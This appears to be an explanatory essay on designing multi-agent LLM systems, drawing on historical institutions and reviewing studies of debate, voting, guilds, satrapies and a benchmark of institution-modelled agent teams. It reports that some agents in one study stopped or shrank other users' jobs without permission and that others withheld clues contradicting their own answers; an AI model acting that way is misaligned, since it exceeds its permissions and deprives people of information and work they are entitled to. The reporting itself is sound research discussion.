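A group of agents that discusses a question and then votes may do better than one agent simply because it votes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of voting. Five agents, all copies of one model, answered each question independently, and the researchers recorded the majority answer. The agents then read each other's answers, revised their own over two to five rounds, and voted again. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions, and for debate it shows the best of the nine versions tested.

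| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting produced most of the improvement, and debate then tended to reduce it. For Qwen, the gap between them comes almost entirely from one set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and the version of debate that did best overall scored 76%. The two averaged almost the same on the other six sets. Choi and colleagues also tested agents with assigned roles, such as doctor and psychologist. Debate then beat voting by up to two points on medical questions, but voting still did better on school mathematics.

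Choi and colleagues also explain this mathematically. Suppose an agent has ten units of belief, seven on the right answer and three on the wrong one, so it answers correctly 70% of the time. It hears one answer from a peer that is equally accurate, and adds one unit to that answer. With probability 0.7 its belief in the right answer rises to 8/11, and with probability 0.3 it falls to 7/11. Its expected belief in the right answer is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11, which is exactly 70% again. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Discussion makes the agents more alike without making them more accurate on average.

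This explanation assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. If right answers came with better arguments, and agents could recognise them as better, beliefs would drift towards the truth, as defenders of debate expect. But the agents' average accuracy in these experiments stayed roughly flat.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, tested whether any benefit of debate comes just from thinking for longer. Three copies of a model answered 2,400 questions. In one condition the agents read each other's answers between rounds, and in the other they reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate beat the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for two of the three models tested, and the third showed no clear gain. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after thinking alone, by 3 to 7 points depending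 on the model. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to about 1.05 independent voters, compared with 1.7 to 2.1 for agents that never talked.

Unanimous agreement after a debate is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a single answer. The 99.7% figure for a 7–0 result applies only if the agents vote before they discuss the question.

Batra and colleagues also varied how they described the agent that had written a message. In all three models, a good track record made the message more persuasive than a professorship did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace speakers' liability with a record of past failures. However, the researchers only had to state the records, while a real system would have to keep accurate ones.

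Forcing agents to agree seems to be worse than letting them talk. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged debates, and their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when they then had to reach a consensus. Panels that voted showed no such fall. An Athenian jury, which voted without discussion, looks like a better template for these agents than a modern jury, which has to talk until it agrees.

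Most of these experiments gave copies of one model the same information, so the agents had little to add to one another's answers. Discussion works better when the agents differ. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compared a group's agreed estimate with the average of its members' opening estimates. Groups made up of different models beat that average in all four subject areas, while groups made up of copies of one model did not improve on it.

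Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, came closest to testing Ober's idea. They used problems in which each agent holds some of the clues and the group can find the answer only by sharing them. In their model of such a discussion, an agent that privately disagrees with the majority hides this with probability *c*. An agent that goes along with the majority comes to adopt its answer with probability *a*. Open disagreement makes other agents reconsider, and *γ* measures how much more often this corrects a mistake than creates one. A small minority with the right answer can win over the group only if

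*c* < *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*).

For example, if *γ* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is 0.375, so the minority will lose if agents hide their disagreement more than 37.5% of the time.

Across nine language models, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their own limit. The pattern was clear on three of the four sets of problems. When the researchers forced every agent to follow the majority, the gain almost disappeared. Agents hid less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion, so the wording of a role prompt can matter as much here as the voting rule.

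Models that reason at length before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they were quicker to adopt the majority's answer. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that didn't. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, passed on more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion. Some Athenian citizens also kept useful knowledge to themselves, and the city offered crowns and public praise to encourage them to share it. These rewards wouldn't motivate AI agents, but a designer can require each agent to post every relevant fact from its own records before any agent states an opinion.

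For the weekly report, the agents with the invoices, the fault list and last week's report could each post their facts and then vote separately on the plan. The baseline for comparison is a single agent that has all three documents. Athens had to bring people together because no citizen could know what all the others knew. A software designer can often give one agent everything, and needs an assembly only when the material is too long for one context window or when no single agent should see it all.

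## What do guilds, satrapies and feudal domains offer as models of decentralisation?

Persian governors, Japanese lords and European guilds mostly ran their own affairs, whereas the Athenian assembly brought thousands of people together to make one decision. Designers copy the governors, lords and guilds so that agents don't have to wait for a vote or a central office. Whether this helps depends partly on what a designer means by "decentralised".

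### Three meanings of "decentralised"

Decentralisation can mean that units act in parallel, that they decide for themselves, or that they make their own rules. Ten clerks filling in forms act in parallel but decide very little. A shop manager who chooses what to stock decides for herself, under head office's rules. A federal state such as Bavaria also makes some of its own laws.

| Units | Act in parallel? | Decide for themselves? | Make their own rules? |
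|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops in a craft guild | Yes | Partly, since the guild regulates methods and quality | Only together, as a guild |
| Persian satrapies | Yes | Yes, as long as they send tribute and troops | Largely, since they keep local laws |
| Edo domains | Yes | Yes, within limits set by the shogun | Yes, including taxes |
| Agents modelled on Edo domains | Yes | Only how to do their assigned part | No |
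| Agents modelled on satrapies | Yes | Yes, including how they reason | No |

Researchers use "decentralised" inconsistently. Fei and colleagues apply it to their Edo system, in which a coordinator hands parts of a task to units that work in parallel. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call almost the same arrangement centralised, because the units answer to a coordinator and don't communicate with each other. Both labels are reasonable, since the first describes how the work is done and the second describes who directs it. But a reader who assumed that "decentralised" meant the same thing in both papers would compare the wrong results.

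Autonomy is also a matter of degree. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places centralised and decentralised systems on one scale, by how wide a range of decisions the designer leaves to lower-level agents. A finance agent might choose only what order to read invoices in, or it might choose which invoices matter.

### What guilds did

A guild was an association of people in one trade, with legal privileges from a town or ruler. From the thirteenth century, anyone who wanted to practise a craft or trade in most European towns needed a licence from the relevant guild, as Ogilvie explains in *The Economics of Guilds* (2014). Guilds controlled admission through fees and through rules about sex, religion and birth. In sixteenth-century Paris, the grocers' guild charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master.

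Craft guilds also regulated training. A boy typically spent several years as an unpaid or badly paid apprentice, then worked for day wages as a journeyman, and in many guilds had to make a "masterpiece" before he could open his own workshop. Guild inspectors checked finished goods and, for example, put a seal on approved cloth. Courts helped enforce guild rules. In 1669 a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's average annual wage for employing a female servant to weave, which his guild prohibited.

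Guild members shared a reputation. *Crowd Guilds* (2016), which proposes a way to organise human workers on online platforms, notes that guilds known for good work could charge more. If a member of a merchant guild defaulted on a contract, the victim's guild could take reprisals against every member of the defaulter's guild. This gave the other members a reason to punish him, but innocent traders could lose their goods.

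### Did guilds pass on skill or protect their members?

The economic historian S. R. Epstein thought that guilds existed mainly to make training possible. A master pays for training early and recovers the cost once the apprentice becomes useful, but the apprentice may then leave for a rival. The apprentice also runs a risk, because a master can take years of cheap labour and teach very little. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argues that guilds enforced the bargain on both sides and spread the cost of training among their members. Travelling journeymen then carried techniques between towns.

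Sheilagh Ogilvie finds that guilds mostly enriched their members at everyone else's expense and shared some of the profit with the rulers who protected them. Guild training was often a formality. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had served a proper apprenticeship, and many of the rest were masters' sons. Guild inspectors had little reason to be strict with colleagues, and one in Germany complained in 1660 that anyone who spoke up about bad inspections made enemies.

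Much of the dispute is about how powerful guilds were. Epstein points out that in Vienna in 1736 only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild, which would make any monopoly weak. But a guild that couldn't make most masters join would also have had trouble making them train their apprentices properly. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, agrees that masters and apprentices could cheat each other, but finds little evidence that guilds prevented it.

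Ogilvie's best evidence comes from comparing places. Linen weaving, lace making and several other crafts had guilds in much of Germany, Austria and Italy but not in many parts of England and the Low Countries, where people still learned these crafts, often under private contracts that ordinary courts enforced. Epstein would answer that rural industry without guilds used techniques that guild towns had developed. That may be true of some, but it doesn't explain why industry grew so well in England after most guilds had weakened. On the whole, Ogilvie has the stronger case about what guilds achieved, though Epstein identified a problem that some institution had to solve.

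### What each reading suggests for agents

If Epstein is right, a guild of agents should pass on skills. A new agent would start with easy tasks, read notes by agents that had done the work before, and get real work only after passing a test on problems it had not seen. Experienced agents would add to the notes, and someone would check that the additions helped. A developer could test this by giving some agents the notes and others the same number of tokens for practice.

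In Epstein's account, guilds solved the problem that a master could lose years of investment when an apprentice left. This problem largely disappears in software, because a developer can copy a file of notes to a thousand agents for almost nothing. It returns when agents belong to different companies, since rivals may copy the good notes that one company paid for.

Ogilvie's reading of guilds suggests that the agents who do the work shouldn't control who else may do it. Any agent that passes a blind test would be allowed in, and customers or an outside inspector would judge the results. Monopoly profits go to the companies that sell the agents rather than to the agents themselves, so a model provider that ran the admission test would have a reason to favour its own models. To check for this bias, a designer could submit work of equal quality from inside and outside the group and compare how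 often the reviewers accept it.

Quality standards can also be stricter than customers want. In 1661 a German guild refused to seal Jacob Zeyher's cloths, saying they were terrible and so cheap that they hurt the guild. Zeyher replied that people in Offenburg wanted them that way. A reviewing agent that holds every job to one standard would make the same mistake with a user who wants a rough answer in ten seconds.

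### Have developers built guilds of agents?

Several projects use the name "guild". In *Guild Hall*, a system that its developer, rjroy, has archived, a Guild Master assigns work to specialists such as a Guild Artificer, who builds things, and a Guild Warden, who inspects everything but can't make changes. The specialists remember project details between jobs, and the user must accept their work before it reaches the user's own code. But rjroy describes no admission, training or shared reputation, so the system is a coordinator with a team of specialists rather than a guild.

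*Guild*, by another developer, lancekrogers, arranges agents under managers that have managers of their own. The developer reports producing code worth $4 million a day in January 2026, up from $142,000 in June 2025. These values come from COCOMO, a formula that estimates what software would cost to write, mainly from the amount of code, so they would rise if the agents wrote longer programs than necessary. In Rustic AI, a guild is just a configured list of agents with rules for routing messages.

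Agent Guild is closer to a merchant guild. It lets an agent check another's reputation before hiring it, and holds payments in escrow until the deal is complete. In *The Guild Mark*, the commentator mantecanaut predicts that agents will reinvent guilds because no authority vouches for their competence. Ogilvie finds that trade in medieval Europe depended mostly on written records, courts and rulers, with guilds as an occasional supplement, so it is a poor precedent for this prediction.

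Frumkin (2026), in *Convergent Governance Topologies in Specialist Networks*, argues that Florence's 21 guilds (seven major, five intermediate and nine minor) show an arrangement that networks of specialists naturally settle into. Florence did have 21 guilds in 1300, but by Ogilvie's figures Paris had 103 in 1250 and London had 72 livery companies in 1500, so cities do not seem to have converged on one number.

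Nobody appears to have tested a guild-style agent system in a controlled experiment, but researchers have studied reputation by itself. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each of five agents rates the others from its own experience and its peers' reports, giving its own experience more weight to limit the damage from false reports. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents also keep a record of how they think others see them. A test of a whole guild would have to add admission, training and inspection one at a time.

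### Edo domains without the hostages

The nearest tested case is the Edo system of Fei and colleagues, an autonomous cluster with a coordinator, four parallel units and a monitor named after the *metsuke*, the shogunate's inspectors. It did very well on one set of tasks with two of the three models tested.

The monitor is of limited use here because it reads the record only between steps, and the units' parallel work counts as one step. If one unit misreads its instructions in the first minute, the monitor can't stop it from wasting the rest of the step. The monitor's title, *metsuke*, is also slightly inaccurate historically, since the *metsuke* mainly watched the shogun's own retainers, while more senior inspectors called *ōmetsuke* watched the lords.

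Inspectors were a small part of how the shogun controlled about 260 domains. From 1635 most lords had to spend alternate years in Edo, the shogun's capital, and leave their wives and heirs there when they went home, so a lord who rebelled would put his family in danger. Travelling with a large retinue and keeping a mansion in Edo also used up money lords might have spent on soldiers. The shogun could also move a lord to another domain or confiscate his land. In 1862 the shogunate relaxed the rules and let the families leave. Six years later two of the stronger domains led its overthrow, although foreign pressure and debt had weakened it too.

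The agent version has none of these instruments and probably doesn't need them for its purpose. The shogun had to deal with lords who had armies and ambitions, whereas four agents working on one user's task have no territory to defend, and the software can stop them. The test therefore provides some evidence about dividing work among parallel units, but very little about how the shogunate kept powerful subordinates loyal.

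That would matter more if the units belonged to different owners. Each owner could pay a deposit and lose it if its agent broke the rules, which would serve the same purpose as the families that lords had to leave in Edo. A designer could also copy compulsory residence by making each agent do some of its work where the coordinator can see every step, though the owners might object to showing their methods to a competitor.

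### Persian satrapies and the limits of inspection

CivAgent's example of a federation is the Achaemenid Persian Empire (about 550 to 330 BC), which was divided into some 20 provinces under governors called satraps. According to LeoLin990405, CivAgent's developer, the empire demanded tribute and troops but otherwise let Greek cities, Egyptian temples and Jewish communities keep their own ways. In the agent version, each satrap can be a different company's model and can reason in any way, as long as it returns its result in a standard form with a confidence score and the time taken.

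*CivAgent Series (VII)* recommends this pattern when information is scattered and local conditions vary. It cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that people on the spot know things no central planner can collect. For AI agents, this is a good reason only if the local agent can see something the centre can't, such as a customer's private files.

LeoLin990405 matches three Persian institutions to software:

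- The Royal Road had 111 relay stations over about 2,700 kilometres. Mounted couriers covered it in seven days, compared with 90 for ordinary travellers. In software this becomes a fast channel for urgent messages.
- The "King's Eyes and Ears" were inspectors who arrived unannounced. They become random checks of the agents' output.
- Annual tribute becomes a heartbeat, the regular signal by which a program shows that it is still running. If the tribute is late or short, the centre investigates.

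Paying tribute is a weak sign of good behaviour. Xenophon, who served under the Persian prince Cyrus the Younger, says that Cyrus kept sending the king tribute from his cities while raising the army with which he tried to depose him in 401 BC. Likewise, an agent can return a wrong result on time, in the right form and with a stated confidence of 0.85.

Random checks are supposed to catch this. Most of what we know about the King's Eyes and Ears comes from Greek writers, and some historians doubt that these inspectors were a regular service. LeoLin990405 claims that checking about √*n* of *n* outputs gives the same quality as checking all of them. Suppose that agents produce 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad, and an inspector checks 100 at random. The chance of finding at least one bad output is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. On average, the inspector finds one of the 100 bad outputs.

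A satrap who feared an inspection might behave well all year, but the threat of inspection may not affect how an agent behaves. Random checks still let a designer estimate how often each agent is wrong, replace the bad ones and review their earlier output.

LeoLin990405 also compares the empire to databases with eventual consistency. Such a database keeps copies of the same data in several places, and the copies may differ for a while after a change but end up the same if the changes stop. For example, a new profile picture may appear in London a few seconds before it appears in Tokyo. The comparison is loose, because the satrapies weren't copies of anything and the king didn't want Egypt to end up with the same laws as Babylon. LeoLin990405's description is closer to management by exception, in which the centre steps in only when a figure looks wrong. The difference matters for agents because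 a delay that is harmless for a profile picture can let two agents sell the same last seat on a plane. CivAgent reports no test of the pattern.

### Centralised, decentralised and isolated agents compared

Kim and colleagues ran the best-known controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two sets, which left 260 configurations. In the centralised team, a coordinator directs agents that don't talk to each other. In the decentralised team, all the agents debate until they agree. In the independent team, the agents work in isolation and the program joins their answers without a vote. The hybrid team is centralised but allows some direct contact between agents.

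The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets.

| Task | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

Judging from the logs, financial analysis and crafting probably came out so differently because the analysis was easier to divide among agents. To assess a merger, one agent could read the news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting a wall took a single agent three steps: looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting it. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, and spent most of its effort on messages.

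Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a useful warning, but it has exceptions. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and debate between agents still helped slightly. On a set of command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, about as often as in financial analysis, but the centralised team succeeded even less often, at 28%. How well a task divides seems to matter at least as much as how hard it is.

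In the study, errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures are easy to misread. They estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent teams also had a handicap that a designer could easily remove, since nobody compared their agents' answers or took a vote.

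Each arrangement in the study had the same budget, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task on average. This is the right comparison for someone who wants the best result from a fixed number of tokens, but it puts teams at a disadvantage because they have to divide a small budget and use some of it to communicate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets each arrangement use as many tokens as its structure needs, while giving all of them access to the same information. A designer ought to know both results, since a team may perform better but not by enough to justify the tokens it uses.

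Teams also show little advantage in later work with equal budgets. *PACE* (2026) brings together 516 multi-agent configurations from earlier studies. In 96 comparisons with equal thinking tokens, teams scored 0.7 percentage points lower than single agents on average. In 18 others, which seem to come from Kim and colleagues' data, centralised teams scored 4.2 points lower. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In one set of experiments, five debating agents beat a single answer by 4.5 points but fell 3.1 points short of a majority vote among five separate answers.

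*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of the tokens. Token use doesn't measure quality, so a team of eight may still produce worse software than a team of three.

### When every user has their own agent

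The agents in these studies all worked for the same user. Feudal lords had their own interests, as do users whose agents share a calendar or a budget. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five recent models.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens and a budget of 100 million. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message each other and 7% for a team that couldn't communicate. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted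 fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Some agents behaved more like feuding lords. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a designer who looked only at the total score would miss the problem.

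Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. With a leader told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. A shared rule could also replace a leader. In another setting, four users wanted their code merged before a deadline, and Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. The teams reached about 97% when the agents were told the release manager's order of priority, with or without a leader.

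The coordinator could see every user's request, so some of its advantage might come from information rather than authority. A third setting, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, helps to separate the two. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. But in 80% of the teams' failures, some agent had all the facts by the end and the patient still didn't get an appointment. Clearer booking instructions raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator didn't receive those instructions and might have improved with them as well.

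Letting agents message each other didn't always help. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 agents did better without messaging (81%) than with it (70%), probably because they could still read and write shared patient notes.

A leader made almost no difference in the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Somebody sent the request to the agent placing the order at least 94% of the time, but the message reached that agent's context before the order was placed only 47–67% of the time. When failed cases were rerun with Opus 5, trying again with no changes honoured the request in 46% of them, and letting only a leader place the order did so in 47%. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages did so in 73%.

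### Where parallel autonomy helps and where it hurts

Parallel units help most when their parts of the task don't depend on each other. If a share *d* of the work has to happen in order and the rest divides evenly among *n* agents, the job takes *d* + (1 − *d*) ÷ *n* of the time one agent needs. With four agents, that is 40% if a fifth of the work has to happen in order, and 85% if four fifths does. In the second case, if messages add another 20%, the team is slower than one agent.

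Results also need to be easy to check, because a coordinator that lets its agents choose their methods can judge them only by their results. The agents that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could work on different parts because the checker would reject a false step whoever wrote it. A weekly report has no such checker. The coordinator can easily check the finance agent's total against the invoices, but the agent's opinion that spending is "under control" is harder to verify, so the coordinator should ask for the figures behind it.

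Sharing resources causes problems even when no agent is selfish, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs by spreading their requests well. With one model, groups completed an average of 6 jobs. The average fell to 5.1 when all nine agents had the same number in their prompts and rose to 7.25 when each had a different number. A second model also did best with different numbers, but a third chose the same option every time regardless of its number.

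A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing the resource beforehand, as each Edo domain supported itself from its own taxes. In the scenario with 100 million tokens, each of the four researchers would get 25 million. Nobody could then take another's share, but one researcher's trivial jobs might run while another's urgent ones stopped halfway. If some jobs matter much more than others, the agents need a common order of priority or a leader who can set one.

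## What happened when seven institutions were given the same tasks?

Kim and colleagues compared teams that were not based on historical institutions. Fei and colleagues gave their seven governments and a single agent the same two sets of tasks, using three language models: MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer versions have since replaced all three.

The scores varied widely. The Tang system earned 88% with one model and 22% with another. Fei and colleagues conclude that structure largely determines how well a group of agents performs, and that no structure is best everywhere. Judging by their figures, some of these systems almost certainly failed badly, but it is much less clear why.

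### The two sets of tasks

PinchBench is a set of 23 office and programming tasks that the software company Kilo Code made to help people choose a model for OpenClaw. According to Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*, the tasks include turning a request into a calendar file, looking up a share price, sorting emails by urgency, answering questions about a PDF and generating an image. A program grades some tasks by checking the agent's files and the record of its actions, a Claude model grades others against a list of criteria, and some tasks use both methods. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, so one task is worth 4.3 percentage points of the total.

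ClaweBench has 104 longer tasks, in 24 categories and at six levels of difficulty. They take more steps and use more tools.

Eight systems, three models and two benchmarks make 48 combinations. Fei and colleagues ran each combination once.

### Scores on PinchBench

| Institution | Pattern | Agents | Gate density | MiniMax | Kimi | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | pipeline | 1 | 0 | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
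| Qin-Han China | pipeline | 5 | 0 | 79.5% | 30.2% | 65.3% |
| Soviet Union | pipeline | 5 | 0 | 61.6% | 8.7% | 63.4% |
| Mongol Empire | pipeline | 6 | 0 | 59.3% | **67.3%** | 46.3% |
| Tang China | gated pipeline | 10 | 0.17 | **88.2%** | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| United States | gated pipeline | 8 | 0.56 | 43.0% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Edo Japan | autonomous cluster | 8 | 0 | 83.7% | 12.3% | **87.7%** |
| Athens | consensus | 10 | 0 | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |

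The Tang system came first on MiniMax, the Mongol system on Kimi and the Edo system on Gemini. Fei and colleagues emphasise the gap between the best and worst institutions, which they report as 57.1 points on MiniMax, 58.6 on Kimi and 60.5 on Gemini. The MiniMax figure counts the single agent as an institution. Without the single agent, the American system is the worst and the gap is still 45.2 points.

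Edo had the best trade-off between score and token use where it worked. On MiniMax, it scored 4.5 points lower than the Tang system, a difference of about one task, but used roughly half as many tokens (48,000 per task against 92,000). On Gemini, it beat the single agent by 24 points and used slightly fewer tokens.

Fei and colleagues also counted the tasks on which each system scored exactly zero. Combining those counts with the averages gives each system's score on the tasks where it earned anything at all:

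| Institution | MiniMax | Kimi | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | 8 tasks, 89% | 5 tasks, 100% | 19 tasks, 77% |
| Qin-Han China | 21 tasks, 87% | 7 tasks, 99% | 19 tasks, 79% |
| Soviet Union | 15 tasks, 94% | 2 tasks, 100% | 19 tasks, 77% |
| Mongol Empire | 16 tasks, 85% | 18 tasks, 86% | 14 tasks, 76% |
| Tang China | 23 tasks, 88% | 5 tasks, 99% | 8 tasks, 78% |
| United States | 11 tasks, 90% | 3 tasks, 100% | 14 tasks, 84% |
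| Edo Japan | 22 tasks, 88% | 3 tasks, 94% | 23 tasks, 88% |
| Athens | 17 tasks, 93% | 3 tasks, 99% | 15 tasks, 89% |

The institutions differed mostly in how many tasks they failed completely. On MiniMax, the Tang system averaged 88% on the tasks where it earned credit, and the single agent averaged 89%. The Tang average probably includes harder tasks, since the system earned some credit on all 23, so its work may have been better than this comparison suggests. But the single agent mostly got a task nearly right or earned nothing. This suggests that the Chancellery's main contribution was not catching mistakes in otherwise decent work, since one would then expect many half-right answers from the single agent.

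### The gate loop

When the Tang system ran on Kimi, 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. Its Chancellery rejected plans up to 15 times in a row. The average task took 26.7 steps, compared with 5.9 on MiniMax.

The tasks can't all have had the same chance of approval in every round. If they had, 5 out of 23 passing within 15 rounds would imply a chance of about 1.6% per round (1 − (18/23)^(1/15)). The 18 stuck tasks took 576 of the roughly 614 steps in the run, which leaves an average of about 7.6 steps for each of the other five. A plan that passes immediately takes five steps and each rejection adds two, so these five plans were rejected little more than once on average. With a 1.6% chance per round, they would have taken about 19 steps each on average.

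The Chancellery seems to have approved a plan early or not at all. If so, a limit of three or four rejections would have saved most of the tokens and lost few or no finished tasks.

The loop wasted tokens, but it may not have lowered the score. The Tang system scored 21.6% using 89,000 tokens per task, and the single agent scored 21.7% using 4,000. Systems without gates also scored very poorly on Kimi. The Edo system took its usual three steps per task and still scored zero on 20 of the 23 tasks. The ministries might well have failed too if the Chancellery had let the plans through. Rerunning the tasks with the loop guard set to act after a few rejections would easily test this.

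The Tang system also collapsed on Gemini, scoring 27.2% against the single agent's 63.8%. The loop doesn't explain this, because the average task took only 5.6 steps, so most plans must have passed quickly. Something probably went wrong in the plans or after approval. The cause may be the rule that all six ministries must succeed, or details may have been lost between the plan and the ministries. Working in parallel can't be the whole problem, since the Edo system also worked in parallel and earned something on every task. Reading the logs might reveal the cause, and a second run might show whether the first was unlucky.

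### Does gate density predict anything?

Fei and colleagues propose that gate density predicts gate loops. They suspect that every combination of model and task has an ideal density, which falls as tasks get more complex.

Only two of the designs have gates. The American system, which has more of them, can't loop because a rejection ends the task. The Tang system looped on one of three models. What happens after a rejection seems to predict looping much better than the number of gates does.

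The American system failed in a different way. Work has to pass five gates, so even if each gate approved 90% of good work, only 59% would get through. On MiniMax, the system earned credit on 11 of 23 tasks (48%), the rate expected if each gate let through about 86%. Fei and colleagues attribute the zeros on the other 12 tasks to rejections.

The Edo system, which has no gates, varied most from model to model, with 75 points between its best and worst model. Of the two gated systems, the Tang varied by 67 points and the American by 38, less than the single agent's 42. Only the Mongol system varied less than the American one. These scores don't support the paradox the paper describes, in which gates should make a system more robust but the two gated designs vary most.

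### Was the single agent a fair baseline?

Fei and colleagues take the single agent's 15 scores of zero on MiniMax as a sign that one agent can't handle complex tasks without some form of governance. But PinchBench is designed to test single agents in OpenClaw, and they usually do well on it.

Kimi K2.5 is the clearest case. SuanNi's *PinchBench Reveals Real‑World Performance of LLMs on OpenClaw Tasks* gives it a score of 93.4%, taken from the early public rankings. That score may reflect a good run or an incomplete one. Kilo acknowledges in *PinchBench 2.0 is here* that the original rankings averaged only the tasks a run had completed, so an agent that did one easy task perfectly could outrank one that did all 23. OpenClaw Report (2026) gives a safer figure, a March average of 80.1%, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8%. In the experiment by Fei and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 working alone scored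 21.7%.

Some of that 58-point difference could come from changes in the tasks or the grading. Kilo also found that grading sometimes started before the record of a run was complete, which silently produced wrong scores, and that at least one task was practically impossible. OpenClaw Report says that nearly every model scored close to zero on generating an image, perhaps because the test environment often lacked a tool for it. But one impossible task lowers a score by only 4.3 points. Faulty grading would have to be very common to turn 80% into 22%, and the Mongol system's 67.3% on the same model shows that Kimi's work could get high marks from the grader.

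A fault in how the experiment connected Kimi to its tools or to the grader seems more likely. The single Kimi agent earned nothing on 18 tasks and practically full marks on the rest, whereas a weak model would normally leave some work half-finished. The agent also used only 4,000 tokens per task on average, about a sixtieth of what the single Gemini agent used, although the tasks include reading reports and searching through email. It looks as though the Kimi agent often stopped before doing the work, or answered in a form the grader couldn't use.

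For comparison, *OpenClaw-Skill* (2026), a paper on training small models to follow reusable instructions, reports an average PinchBench score of 31.8% for Qwen3-4B, which has only four billion parameters. On another set of OpenClaw tasks in the paper, Qwen3-4B scored 7.0 points and Kimi K2.5 scored 51.9, so it would be strange if Kimi K2.5 were really worse at PinchBench.

The MiniMax baseline is harder to judge. SuanNi puts MiniMax M2.5 at 35.5%, close to the 31.1% that Fei and colleagues found, so their set-up may not explain the low score. But the versions before and after it did much better, with M2.1 averaging 82.7% in Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw* and M2.7 averaging 82.8% in *OpenClaw-Skill*. M2.5 itself scored 88.2% inside the Tang system, so it evidently could do the tasks, but something often stopped it from doing them alone.

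If M2.5 tends to stop too early, an institution might help just by giving it more turns. The single agent got one step, while the Tang system got about six. That would be a real benefit, but telling the single agent to check whether it had finished might achieve the same with less computation. Fei and colleagues didn't test a single agent with several turns.

Small differences in set-up can have effects as large as any in this experiment. *Claw-SWE-Bench* tests agents like OpenClaw on real programming problems, using an adapter, the code that connects an agent to a test. With no change of institution, the same model in the same agent program solved 19.1% of the problems with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

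All eight systems used the same connection to each model. If that connection was faulty for Kimi, the Kimi column shows how well each institution tolerated the fault. The Mongol system scored highest with Kimi, for reasons nobody has explained, but still scored below the average for an ordinary single agent.

### What happened on longer tasks

On ClaweBench the institutions were much closer together:

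| Institution | MiniMax | Kimi | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | 45.0% | 47.3% | 20.0% |
| Qin-Han China | **49.8%** | 55.0% | **25.4%** |
| Soviet Union | 47.1% | **55.5%** | 23.6% |
| Mongol Empire | 46.7% | 51.4% | 23.6% |
| Tang China | 44.9% | 49.5% | 21.9% |
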